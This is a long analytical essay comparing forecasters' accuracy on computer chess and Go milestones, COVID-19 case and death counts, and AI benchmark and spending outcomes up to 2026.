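Levy's trend line was 14 years closer to the actual date than his later answer in the survey, even though Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster between the two forecasts. He had won money from AI researchers who were too optimistic, and that may have taught him to discount evidence of progress.

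Hyatt, who wrote the leading program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the Edmonton survey. He pushed his date back after puzzling for a couple of years over one kind of position, in which a pawn has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Such a pawn can win the game or become a burden. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search deeply enough to find out. He was right about the weakness, but Deep Blue won without programs having a human's judgement of such positions. The energy experts who knew every obstacle to cheaper solar panels made much the same mistake. Hyatt added that Deep Blue's tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it searched 14 plies deep, which he doubted it would, but it won while typically searching only 12.

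Kasparov's forecasts were less accurate. In January 1988, a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way", but one did ten months later. In 1990 he told Hsu's team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He later lost to a machine that searched 200 million positions a second.

Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has the best result in the table, but the evidence for what he predicted is some of the weaker evidence here. By his own later account, he worked out how many moves ahead a champion-level program would have to look, then extrapolated the growth of computing power. The date given here comes from *'Human' machines*, a 1999 Christian Science Monitor article that credits it to his 1990 book. A newspaper summary written after the event could easily have reduced a range to a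 single year.

The smaller errors in the table mean little, because the date of the match also depended on IBM's budget and Kasparov's willingness to play. One participant in the Usenet discussion answered "never", arguing that no champion would agree to a match he might lose. It is also unclear whether the Edmonton question meant a match or a single game. Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2.

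### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot*, give two reasons why the methods that worked for chess failed in Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. Scoring a position is also much harder, because a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it.

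Hsu thought that more speed would solve both problems. In 2007 he forecast that the brute-force search that had worked in chess could produce a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years. He argued that two kinds of pruning together would reduce the effective number of moves to its fourth root, so 200 moves would become about 4, fewer than the 6 that Deep Blue faced in chess. Scoring each final position might still require searching up to a million more positions, so he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from putting a faster Deep Blue on one chip, another 100 from combining 480 such chips, and another 100 from ten years of Moore's law.

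Go programmers were already moving to a different method, *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a move, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and counts how often it wins. If it won 73% of the random games after one move and 54% after another, it would spend more time exploring replies to the first. The method requires almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Schaeffer and colleagues report that programs improved dramatically when researchers adopted it around 2005, but more slowly in the years just before 2014.

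Handicaps give a rough measure of this progress, since a weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board. In August 2008, the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. In March 2012, Zen won with four stones. At that rate, about 1.4 stones a year, programs would have needed no handicap by early 2015. But the best result that Schaeffer and colleagues could cite in July 2014 was still a four-stone win, by a program called Crazy Stone. computer-go.info lists a three-stone win by Zen in March 2016. Zen's two wins give a rate of one stone every four years, which implies even games in about 2028. These projected dates are reconstructions from single games against professionals of different strengths, but they show that the projection depended heavily on the period chosen, as it did for sequencing costs.

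Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, estimated in 2014 that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years. His date was about eight years too late, although it was a reasonable reading of the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best players, which is too vague to score.

### What neural networks changed

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. In Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a "policy network" predicted the next move, so the search could concentrate on a few likely ones. A "value network" estimated the winner from the position on the board, so the program did not have to play every line to the end. In an invented example, if every position allows 250 moves, looking three moves ahead means examining 15.6 million positions. If the policy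 network leaves five plausible moves each time, the search examines 125.

Hsu's forecast of 2017 was off by only a year, but progress did not come from faster search, as he had expected. He had wanted a machine that searched a million times more positions than Deep Blue. According to Google, AlphaGo searched thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue, which is at least a billion times fewer than Hsu had wanted. Anyone who invested in faster search hardware because of his forecast would have backed the wrong technology.

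Specialists had some warning. In December 2014, a group that included David Silver and Aja Huang, who later led AlphaGo's design, published a network that had learned from professional games. It predicted the expert's next move 55% of the time and beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97% of games without looking ahead. A reader could have concluded that the network had learned some of the judgement that programmers had failed to write down, and that adding search would make it much stronger.

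A specialist who took the 2014 results seriously would have had good reason to shorten Coulom's ten-year estimate, but little reason to name 2016. Like AlphaGo, Facebook's DarkForest combined a neural network with tree search, but in the same month that AlphaGo beat Lee, DarkForest lost to a professional at the event where Zen won with three stones.

The evidence that experts in general expected Go to take ten more years is also weak. Google made this claim when it announced AlphaGo, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* and Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* made similar claims around then. All three statements came after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, and Google had an interest in making the win look surprising. Coulom's estimate shows that at least one leading programmer held this view beforehand, but there was no Go equivalent of the Edmonton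 survey.

### Three kinds of practitioner

The word "practitioner" covers three groups of people in these stories, and their forecasts erred in different ways.

*Practitioners of the game* are the players, who know what it takes for a person to win. They tended to underestimate computers. Kasparov is the clearest case, because others recorded what he said before the outcome was known. Fan Hui told Scientific American that he had expected to beat AlphaGo, but he said so after losing 5–0, so it does not count as a forecast.

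*Practitioners of the reigning method* build the best existing programs. Hyatt and Coulom were in this group, and both predicted dates that were too late. They understood their programs' weaknesses, and in effect they forecast how long their own method would take to overcome them. Zen's slow progress suggests that Coulom's ten-year forecast may have been optimistic for Monte Carlo search alone. David Fotland, who had also written a Go program, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

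*Practitioners of a new method* see its early results before others do, but they tended to give dates that were too early. Hsu's dates for chess were three to five years early, and Simon and Newell, who were also promoting a new approach, were 30 years early. In Go, the group that matters most is AlphaGo's designers, but dated forecasts they made before it beat Fan Hui are hard to find. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said his team felt ready to challenge the world champion, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, but he said this shortly before the match with Lee, about a program that already existed.

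The groups overlap. Hayward, Lu and Müller (2017) note in *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player* that Silver and Huang were alumni of the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer and Müller worked on the leading method. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their 2014 article that machine learning had produced no truly successful approach to the related problem of building programs that learn any game from its rules alone.

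An outsider choosing between these groups in advance would have done better to look at direct contests between methods than to trust whoever had the newest idea, because most new ideas fail. In 1987, Hsu's ChipTest, a machine built from parts worth at most $1,000, won the North American computer championship without losing a game and beat Hyatt's Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer. Those results were a good reason to give Hsu's predicted dates more weight than Hyatt's from then on. Simon and Newell had no comparable result in 1957, when, as Hsu and colleagues note, no program could yet play by the full rules of chess.

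## Who forecast the COVID-19 pandemic best?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies published new figures every day, and dozens of teams recorded weekly forecasts of the same numbers. Forecasters could soon learn whether they were right, whereas forecasters of chess and Go had waited years. Specialists and outsiders have rarely been compared so directly. Trends were also hard to extrapolate, because an epidemic's growth rate can change within days.

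### Why an epidemic grows exponentially and then stops

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If R stays at 2, then 100 cases lead to 200, those lead to 400, and growth is exponential. But R changes. In a simple model:

R = R₀ × c × s

R₀ is the reproduction number at the start, when people behave normally and nobody is immune. c is the amount of contact between people as a share of normal, and s is the share of the population that can still catch the disease. Suppose R₀ is 2.5. If people halve their contacts and a fifth of them have become immune, R is 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and the number of new cases stops growing.

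A trend line doesn't account for c or s. If a town has 100 cases and the number doubles every 3 days, it doubles ten times in 30 days, so the line forecasts about 102,000 cases. Suppose the town closes its bars and schools, so that from day 15, when there are 3,200 cases, the number doubles only every 12 days. Cases then double 1.25 times in the remaining 15 days and reach about 7,600. The line's forecast is 13 times too high, even though it fitted the first two weeks perfectly.

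A modeller can limit forecast errors by remeasuring the doubling time every few days, as Wang (2020), in *Bending the Curve on Covid-19*, recommended doing with deaths. But a chart can't show why growth has slowed, and the cause affects how long the slowdown will last. Immunity usually takes months to fade, whereas people who have been staying home can start going out again within a week.

### Extrapolating early growth

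The mathematician Grant Sanderson told Good Morning America that recorded cases outside mainland China grew by about 15% a day for six weeks in early 2020, doubling every five days. Some excellent forecasters still didn't expect a large pandemic. Good Judgment Open (2020), a public forecasting site, asked how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, superforecasters gave more than 200,000 cases a 3% chance on 20 February. They saw no reason to change their forecast two weeks later, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. The count passed 200,000, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1.

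Extrapolating the trend would have helped only a modeller who separated China from everywhere else. The WHO had counted about 75,000 cases by 20 February, and the total was growing slowly because China had locked down the worst-hit region. Only about 1,100 of those cases were outside China. If they grew by 15% a day, they would reach about 63,000 by 20 March, bringing the world total to about 138,000. At 18% a day, the world total would be about 209,000. This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, but anyone unsure which rate was right should have given 200,000 cases much more than a 3% chance.

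*Running the Numbers on Coronavirus in America*, from Bacon's Rebellion, sets out a similar calculation for the United States, made on 6 March by the engineer Liz Specht. She multiplied 250 confirmed cases by eight to allow for undetected ones, assumed a doubling every six days, and got one million cases by the end of April and two million by 5 May. Confirmed cases did reach one million in the last days of April. The match was partly luck, since Specht was estimating all infections, which far outnumbered confirmed cases. Her trend line gave a useful warning for about seven weeks but was a poor guide after that, because people had cut their contacts and confirmed cases took until June to reach two million.

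### Curves that bent

As growth slowed, some forecasters assumed it would keep slowing. The table compares the best-known of these forecasts with others from 2020. The White House used forecasts from IHME, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Levitt | February | China: about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths | 80,298 and 3,245 by 16 March |
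| IHME | 9 April | US: 60,400 deaths by early August | 158,000 by 6 August |
| IHME | 15 April | Italy: 21,130 deaths by early August | About 35,000 |
| Youyang Gu | 15 April | Italy: 40,216 deaths by early August | About 35,000 |
| Michael Levitt | 25 July | US: "done in 4 weeks", under 170,000 deaths | 336,802 deaths by the end of the year |
| IHME | 6 August | US: 295,011 deaths by 1 December | About 270,000 |

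Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist with a Nobel Prize in chemistry, noticed at the start of February that deaths in China were growing more slowly each day. Thrive Global calls the forecast he then made "astoundingly prescient". It was good, but the number of cases was easier to predict than the number of deaths, because the world had already recorded 71,800 cases by 17 February, nearly all of them in China. Deaths were a better test of the forecast, since only about 2,000 people had died by then.

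Levitt's July forecast for the United States, which UnHerd reproduces, failed badly. China had kept contacts low until the virus had almost stopped spreading, but Americans resumed contact while most of them could still catch it. Levitt later admitted he had been wrong about the United States.

IHME's first model had a similar flaw. It fitted total deaths to a fixed S-shaped curve, which assumes that daily deaths fall as fast as they rose. Half of all deaths would then occur before the peak in daily deaths, so a country with 30,000 deaths by the peak should end up with 60,000. But daily deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. On 9 April, Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths* reported that the institute had cut its US forecast from nearly 84,000 deaths to 60,400. The actual count passed 60,400 before the end of the month.

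Specialists had objected to the IHME model before the outcome was known. Quartz quotes researchers at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote in April that IHME was using "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". Other epidemiologists warned against using it to decide when to reopen, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*. This is a strong example in favour of practitioners, who could tell that the trend model had the wrong shape because they knew how infections spread.

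### Youyang Gu

Gu, a 26-year-old data scientist trained in computer science and mathematics, began publishing forecasts on his own website in April 2020. His program simulated how many people each day caught the virus, became infectious, and recovered or died. It tried many values for quantities such as R and kept those whose simulated deaths best matched reported deaths, the only daily data it used.

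For the week after 4 May, Gu forecast 10,676 US deaths and IHME forecast 17,201. The actual number was 11,757. IHME had just replaced its model and gone from forecasting too few deaths to too many.

Gu also published weekly comparisons of his model with others. In *Historical Performance* (2020), he found that repeating the previous week's average deaths beat many models over short periods, and that the three best forecasts for US states almost always came from the same five models, including his. He was judging his own work, although he published the code. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models*, an independent comparison of four leading models, found that his was the most accurate at predicting the date when deaths would peak, with errors of about 15 days or less three to six weeks ahead. Forecasts of the peak's height were typically off by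 around 50%.

Gu was an outsider who beat a well-funded institute, but his success is weak evidence that trend modelling beats knowledge of the subject, because his model used the standard theory of how epidemics spread and IHME's first model did not. He stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020, before the deadliest winter wave, so his record leaves out the hardest period to forecast. In February 2021 he forecast a return to normal that summer (Roberts, 2021, *Lessons from the pandemic's superstar data scientist, Youyang Gu*), but the Delta variant then caused another wave.

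Il manifesto reports that IHME's director, Christopher Murray, conceded that Gu's model worked well for short-term forecasting. IHME's later models, which did simulate transmission, were good at longer range. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared models that covered many countries. Among those released in October 2020, IHME's had a median error of 24.6% in total deaths 12 weeks ahead, close to the best model's 23.7%. IHME's own forecasting team made the comparison. Measuring error in total deaths also makes every model look more accurate, because the totals include people who had already died when the forecast was made. When 158,000 people had died in the US, IHME (2020) forecast 295,011 deaths by December. That total was about 9% too high, but the forecast of additional deaths was about 22% too high.

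### What experts expected

Most experts never published a model, but *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of what 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public expected in April 2020. Everyone gave a best guess for the end of the year and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
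|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |

The experts did better than the public on every question, and still did better when the researchers counted only the quarter of the public with the best numerical skills. But the experts were overconfident too. Their ranges contained 1.8 of the four answers on average, while well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three.

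The experts had their largest advantage on questions they could partly look up, since researchers had already published estimates of how deadly the virus was. The number of deaths also depended on what the government and public would do over nine months, and the experts' forecasts of it were too low by a factor of 2.5. The experts included 65 statisticians and only 19 epidemiologists, all recruited through social media. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, similarly found that health workers made better predictions than other people but still greatly underestimated the pandemic.

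For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a narrower group of experts, researchers who model infectious diseases. They ran 13 surveys from February to May 2020, with 41 participants in total and about 19 in a typical week, and averaged the participants' probabilities with equal weights.

Early in the pandemic, these specialists were poor at forecasting even the next few days. In the first four surveys, the median of their combined forecast for reported cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In mid-March, their combined 80% range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500 US cases. The actual count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible, according to Recchia and colleagues. Part of the error came from a rapid increase in testing, which found more cases.

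From the fifth survey on, the average gap was only 2.5%, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in that figure. McAndrew and Reich had begun sending participants weekly feedback on their earlier predictions. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of practice necessary for skilled intuition, but growth was also slowing by then, which made the next week easier to predict.

The modellers were better at judging how bad the year would be. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. Two weeks later, IHME's curve implied 81,000 deaths, ending by August. In early May, the modellers' median was 256,000 deaths, while the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 197,000. Both were below the actual 336,802, but the modellers' was closer.

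Tetlock told Time magazine, in a remark quoted by Penn Today, that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might adapt less nimbly as the crisis developed. The surveys support his point about the warnings. They give less support to his concern about adapting, since the modellers' weekly forecasts improved within about a month.

### Eighteen months of weekly forecasts

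The largest comparison used forecasts that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in every state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021.

The models gave ranges, so the researchers used the *weighted interval score*, which penalises a range for being wide and for missing. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is:

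width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

The full score is a weighted average of the median's error and the penalties for several ranges, and lower is better. For the modellers' 80% range in mid-March, α is 0.2, so the penalty is 71,000 + 10 × 57,561, or about 647,000. A range from 10,500 to 150,000 would have contained the outcome and had a penalty of 139,500.

Each model's score was then divided by the score of a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The best was an *ensemble*, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week. Its ratio was 0.61, so its error was 39% lower than the baseline's.

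Professional background did not predict the rest of the ranking well. A model by Dean Karlen, a physicist, scored 0.64, and one by Steve McConnell, who runs a software consultancy, scored 0.74. A model from epidemiologists at Johns Hopkins University scored 0.99, hardly better than repeating last week's number. Another outsider, Robert Walraven, scored 1.13, so being an outsider was no advantage in itself. Some of the leading models simulated transmission, and others mostly extended patterns in the data. Extra data, such as records of people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy either.

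Errors grew with the forecast horizon. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much. But more models beat the baseline four weeks ahead (19) than one week ahead (11), because last week's deaths predict next week's well but next month's poorly.

The models' main weakness was predicting turning points. Models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Friedman and colleagues found that forecasts of when deaths would peak had a median error of 8 days when made about a week ahead and 29 days when made eight weeks ahead.

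Choosing a forecaster based only on turning points would be a mistake, though. Someone who predicts a peak every week will eventually be right, and Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only turning points rewards such forecasters.

The ensemble ranked first for a given state and week less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its lead over the best single model, which scored 0.63, was small, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams for ten weeks in late 2020 and found that its ensemble did well but did not clearly dominate the individual models.

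### People against models

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues tested what specialists' judgement could add to a model. Between October 2020 and March 2021, they asked volunteers to forecast cases and deaths by adjusting a curve on a website. Just over half of the 32 volunteers called themselves experts, and most came from a group of disease modellers in London.

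The team compared the average of these forecasts with two models of its own. The *renewal model* estimated the current R and held it constant, which extends the latest exponential trend. The *convolution model* predicted deaths from earlier cases, using the usual delay between a positive test and a death. The table gives their errors two weeks ahead, relative to an ensemble of other teams' models, which scores 1.

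| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' average | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

The volunteers beat the other teams' ensemble on cases but lost to it on deaths. A plausible reason is that they could consider news. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November 2020, and although every method missed the change from rising to falling cases, the volunteers adjusted fastest. The renewal model continued the old growth and overshot badly. Deaths two weeks ahead depend mostly on infections that have already happened, so calculating delays carefully matters more for forecasting them, and knowing about a new lockdown matters less.

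The volunteers were very overconfident. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. A typical forecast averaged the predictions of just six people, and the only two who took part every week were members of the research team.

Other studies found similar results. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), the most recent evaluation, compares experts with models on Ebola and reviews three earlier comparisons, which covered flu in the United States and COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. In all three, people tended to forecast cases better than the models did, but the ensemble of models forecast COVID-19 deaths better in both studies that tested this. The results were the same when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

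Familiarity with the disease may matter too. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes an earlier project in which people beat models at forecasting American flu seasons but did worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a virus new to the Americas.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Far fewer died, and critics treated the figure as a failed forecast. The modellers reply that it was a *scenario*, a statement of what would happen under certain conditions. Governments and the public then acted to slow the virus, partly because of the estimate.

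If the forecast of 102,000 cases persuades the town in the earlier example to close its bars and schools, the forecast will look 13 times too high because people believed it. Scoring it against the 7,600 cases that followed would penalise the modeller for a successful warning. The reverse can also happen, when a reassuring forecast encourages people to meet and so causes more infections.

This is a good reply for the Imperial estimate, because Imperial stated the condition it depended on. The International Energy Agency defends its solar scenarios in a similar way. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, extends the defence to IHME's early model, arguing that critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast of what would happen. On this view, the low US numbers were conditional on strict distancing continuing.

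The defence is weaker for Italy. On 15 April, IHME projected 21,130 deaths there by August. Six days later, with the national lockdown still in force, the count had reached 24,648. Since people usually die weeks after infection, no change in behaviour during those six days could have caused the difference.

Scenarios can still be tested if modellers state the conditions in advance. In May 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked their experts how many daily cases Texas would report in mid-June. The median forecast was 1,358 if the state continued to loosen its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the first forecast was off by 23% and the second by 54%. But somebody has to decide which scenario came true. In Georgia, the researchers chose the one without further loosening because the state had extended its stay-at-home order for vulnerable people, even though it had already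 begun to reopen. That choice made the experts' error 18% instead of 75%.

The Forecast Hub tried to avoid the problem by asking teams for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every likely change in policy and behaviour. Most models still depended on assumptions about policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. The models' scores are a fair test of their predictions for the next month. But as Bosse and colleagues point out, an unconditional forecast may not suit an official deciding whether to close schools, because it may already assume that the schools will close.

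## How accurate have AI forecasts by each kind of source been?

AI forecasts usually take longer to resolve than epidemic forecasts, but enough have now resolved to compare the accuracy of practitioners, generalists and trend modellers over one to three years.

The largest comparison of experts with generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, climate, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. The tournament had four stages, and participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

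### Experts and superforecasters

Four questions were about how well AI systems would do on hard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
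| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, multiplying the experts' probabilities gives about 1 in 500 and multiplying the superforecasters' gives about 1 in 32,000, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results depended on the same improvement in language models. If they are treated as a single event, the ratio between the groups' average probabilities is only 2.5 to 1.

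Experts and superforecasters tied across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean technology, where both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and carbon capture, the experts more so. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology in general.

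Individual participants also didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than "no change", but they didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trend line would have beaten people on the AI tests.

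In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began a series of contests in which forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that the actual scores fell in the far right tail of the forecasts. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues' account is more detailed because it separates the results by group and year.

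Generalists don't always do badly on AI. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but by less on AI (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25). The AI questions may just have been harder.

The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Silver's estimate already looks much too long. By July 2026, several models had scores statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By contrast, *AI forecasting in 2026*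 offers a leaderboard on which professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems. But the institute's comparison is demanding because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd.

### Spending on training

The tournament's organisers also asked how much the largest AI training run would cost. For 2024, the experts' median forecast was $60 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Hadshar compared these forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, which put the largest run in 2023 at $60 million. By that estimate, spending had reached the experts' figure a year early and was already well above the superforecasters'.

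The two sides disagreed even more about growth. Starting from $60 million in 2023, the experts' range of 6% to 20% a year gives $90 million to $210 million in 2030, while Epoch's range of 34% to 91% gives $470 million to $5.6 billion. The superforecasters' highest rate was only 11%. Hadshar derived the forecasters' rates from their answers for 2024 and 2050, so a forecaster who expected a rapid rise and then a plateau would appear to expect slow growth throughout. Epoch could also use research published after the tournament closed.

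Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, but growth in computing power allows a rough estimate of later spending. By Sarma and colleagues' figures, the training compute of leading models has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. If the price of computing fell by about 39% a year, as transistor prices did in Farmer and Lafond's data, fourfold growth in compute would require spending to grow about 2.4-fold a year. If that pace continued after 2022, spending has grown beyond both groups' ranges and Epoch's.

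The participants had reasons for caution. One team wrote that the "days of 'easy money' may be over", and others expected cheaper chips or a shortage of training data to hold costs down. One team pointed out that an earlier trend implied the largest experiment would cost at least $200 million by 2021, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The failure of that trend was a fair reason to distrust the next one.

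Small differences in growth rates can move a long-range forecast by decades. Epoch built a model to forecast when AI would raise world output at least 15% above any previous year's. With Epoch's inputs, the median date was 2036. When Hadshar substituted the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, the median moved to 2052 with the experts' numbers and 2065 with the superforecasters'. In a later survey of the participants, experts gave such growth a 16% chance by 2070 and superforecasters 3.75%, far below the 65% and 53% that the model produced with their inputs.

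### A crowd that follows AI closely

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 run by the website AI Digest. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were mostly junior practitioners and enthusiasts, but they included some accomplished forecasters.

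| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
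| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that judgement on a best score of 66.3%. The forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected score.

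The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the outcome partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it, so pooling them brought the overall median close to the outcome.

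On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test was hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers. This expectation seemed well informed about the industry, but it made their forecasts worse.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated baseline, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the baseline, and the same growth from the true total would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so even this group, which had very high expectations of AI, underestimated how fast its sales would rise.

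Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, averaging 81%, so respondents were very well calibrated, much more so than the COVID-19 experts. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Roughly a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

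Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Accurately forecasting next year's scores is therefore poor evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

The two contests don't show that AI enthusiasts are better forecasters than superforecasters, because the conditions differed. The tournament's participants had to forecast two to three years ahead, and they finished a month before ChatGPT was released. AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead and could see the latest scores.

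### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a similar survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already checked her own forecasts. In January 2026 she chose five kinds of task and, for each, named one achievement she thought was about 80% likely by the end of the year and one she thought was about 20% likely.

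Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) assesses the five easier achievements as of 13 August. Two had clearly happened: an AI had finished a Pokémon game at least as capably as a ten-year-old, and several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt, had probably happened. It was unclear whether organising a child's birthday party had been achieved, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close.

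Among the harder achievements, Cotra judged that AI had reached the level of a top mathematics journal "in spirit". AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs checked by computer, but she was less sure that an AI could write the paper unaided. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

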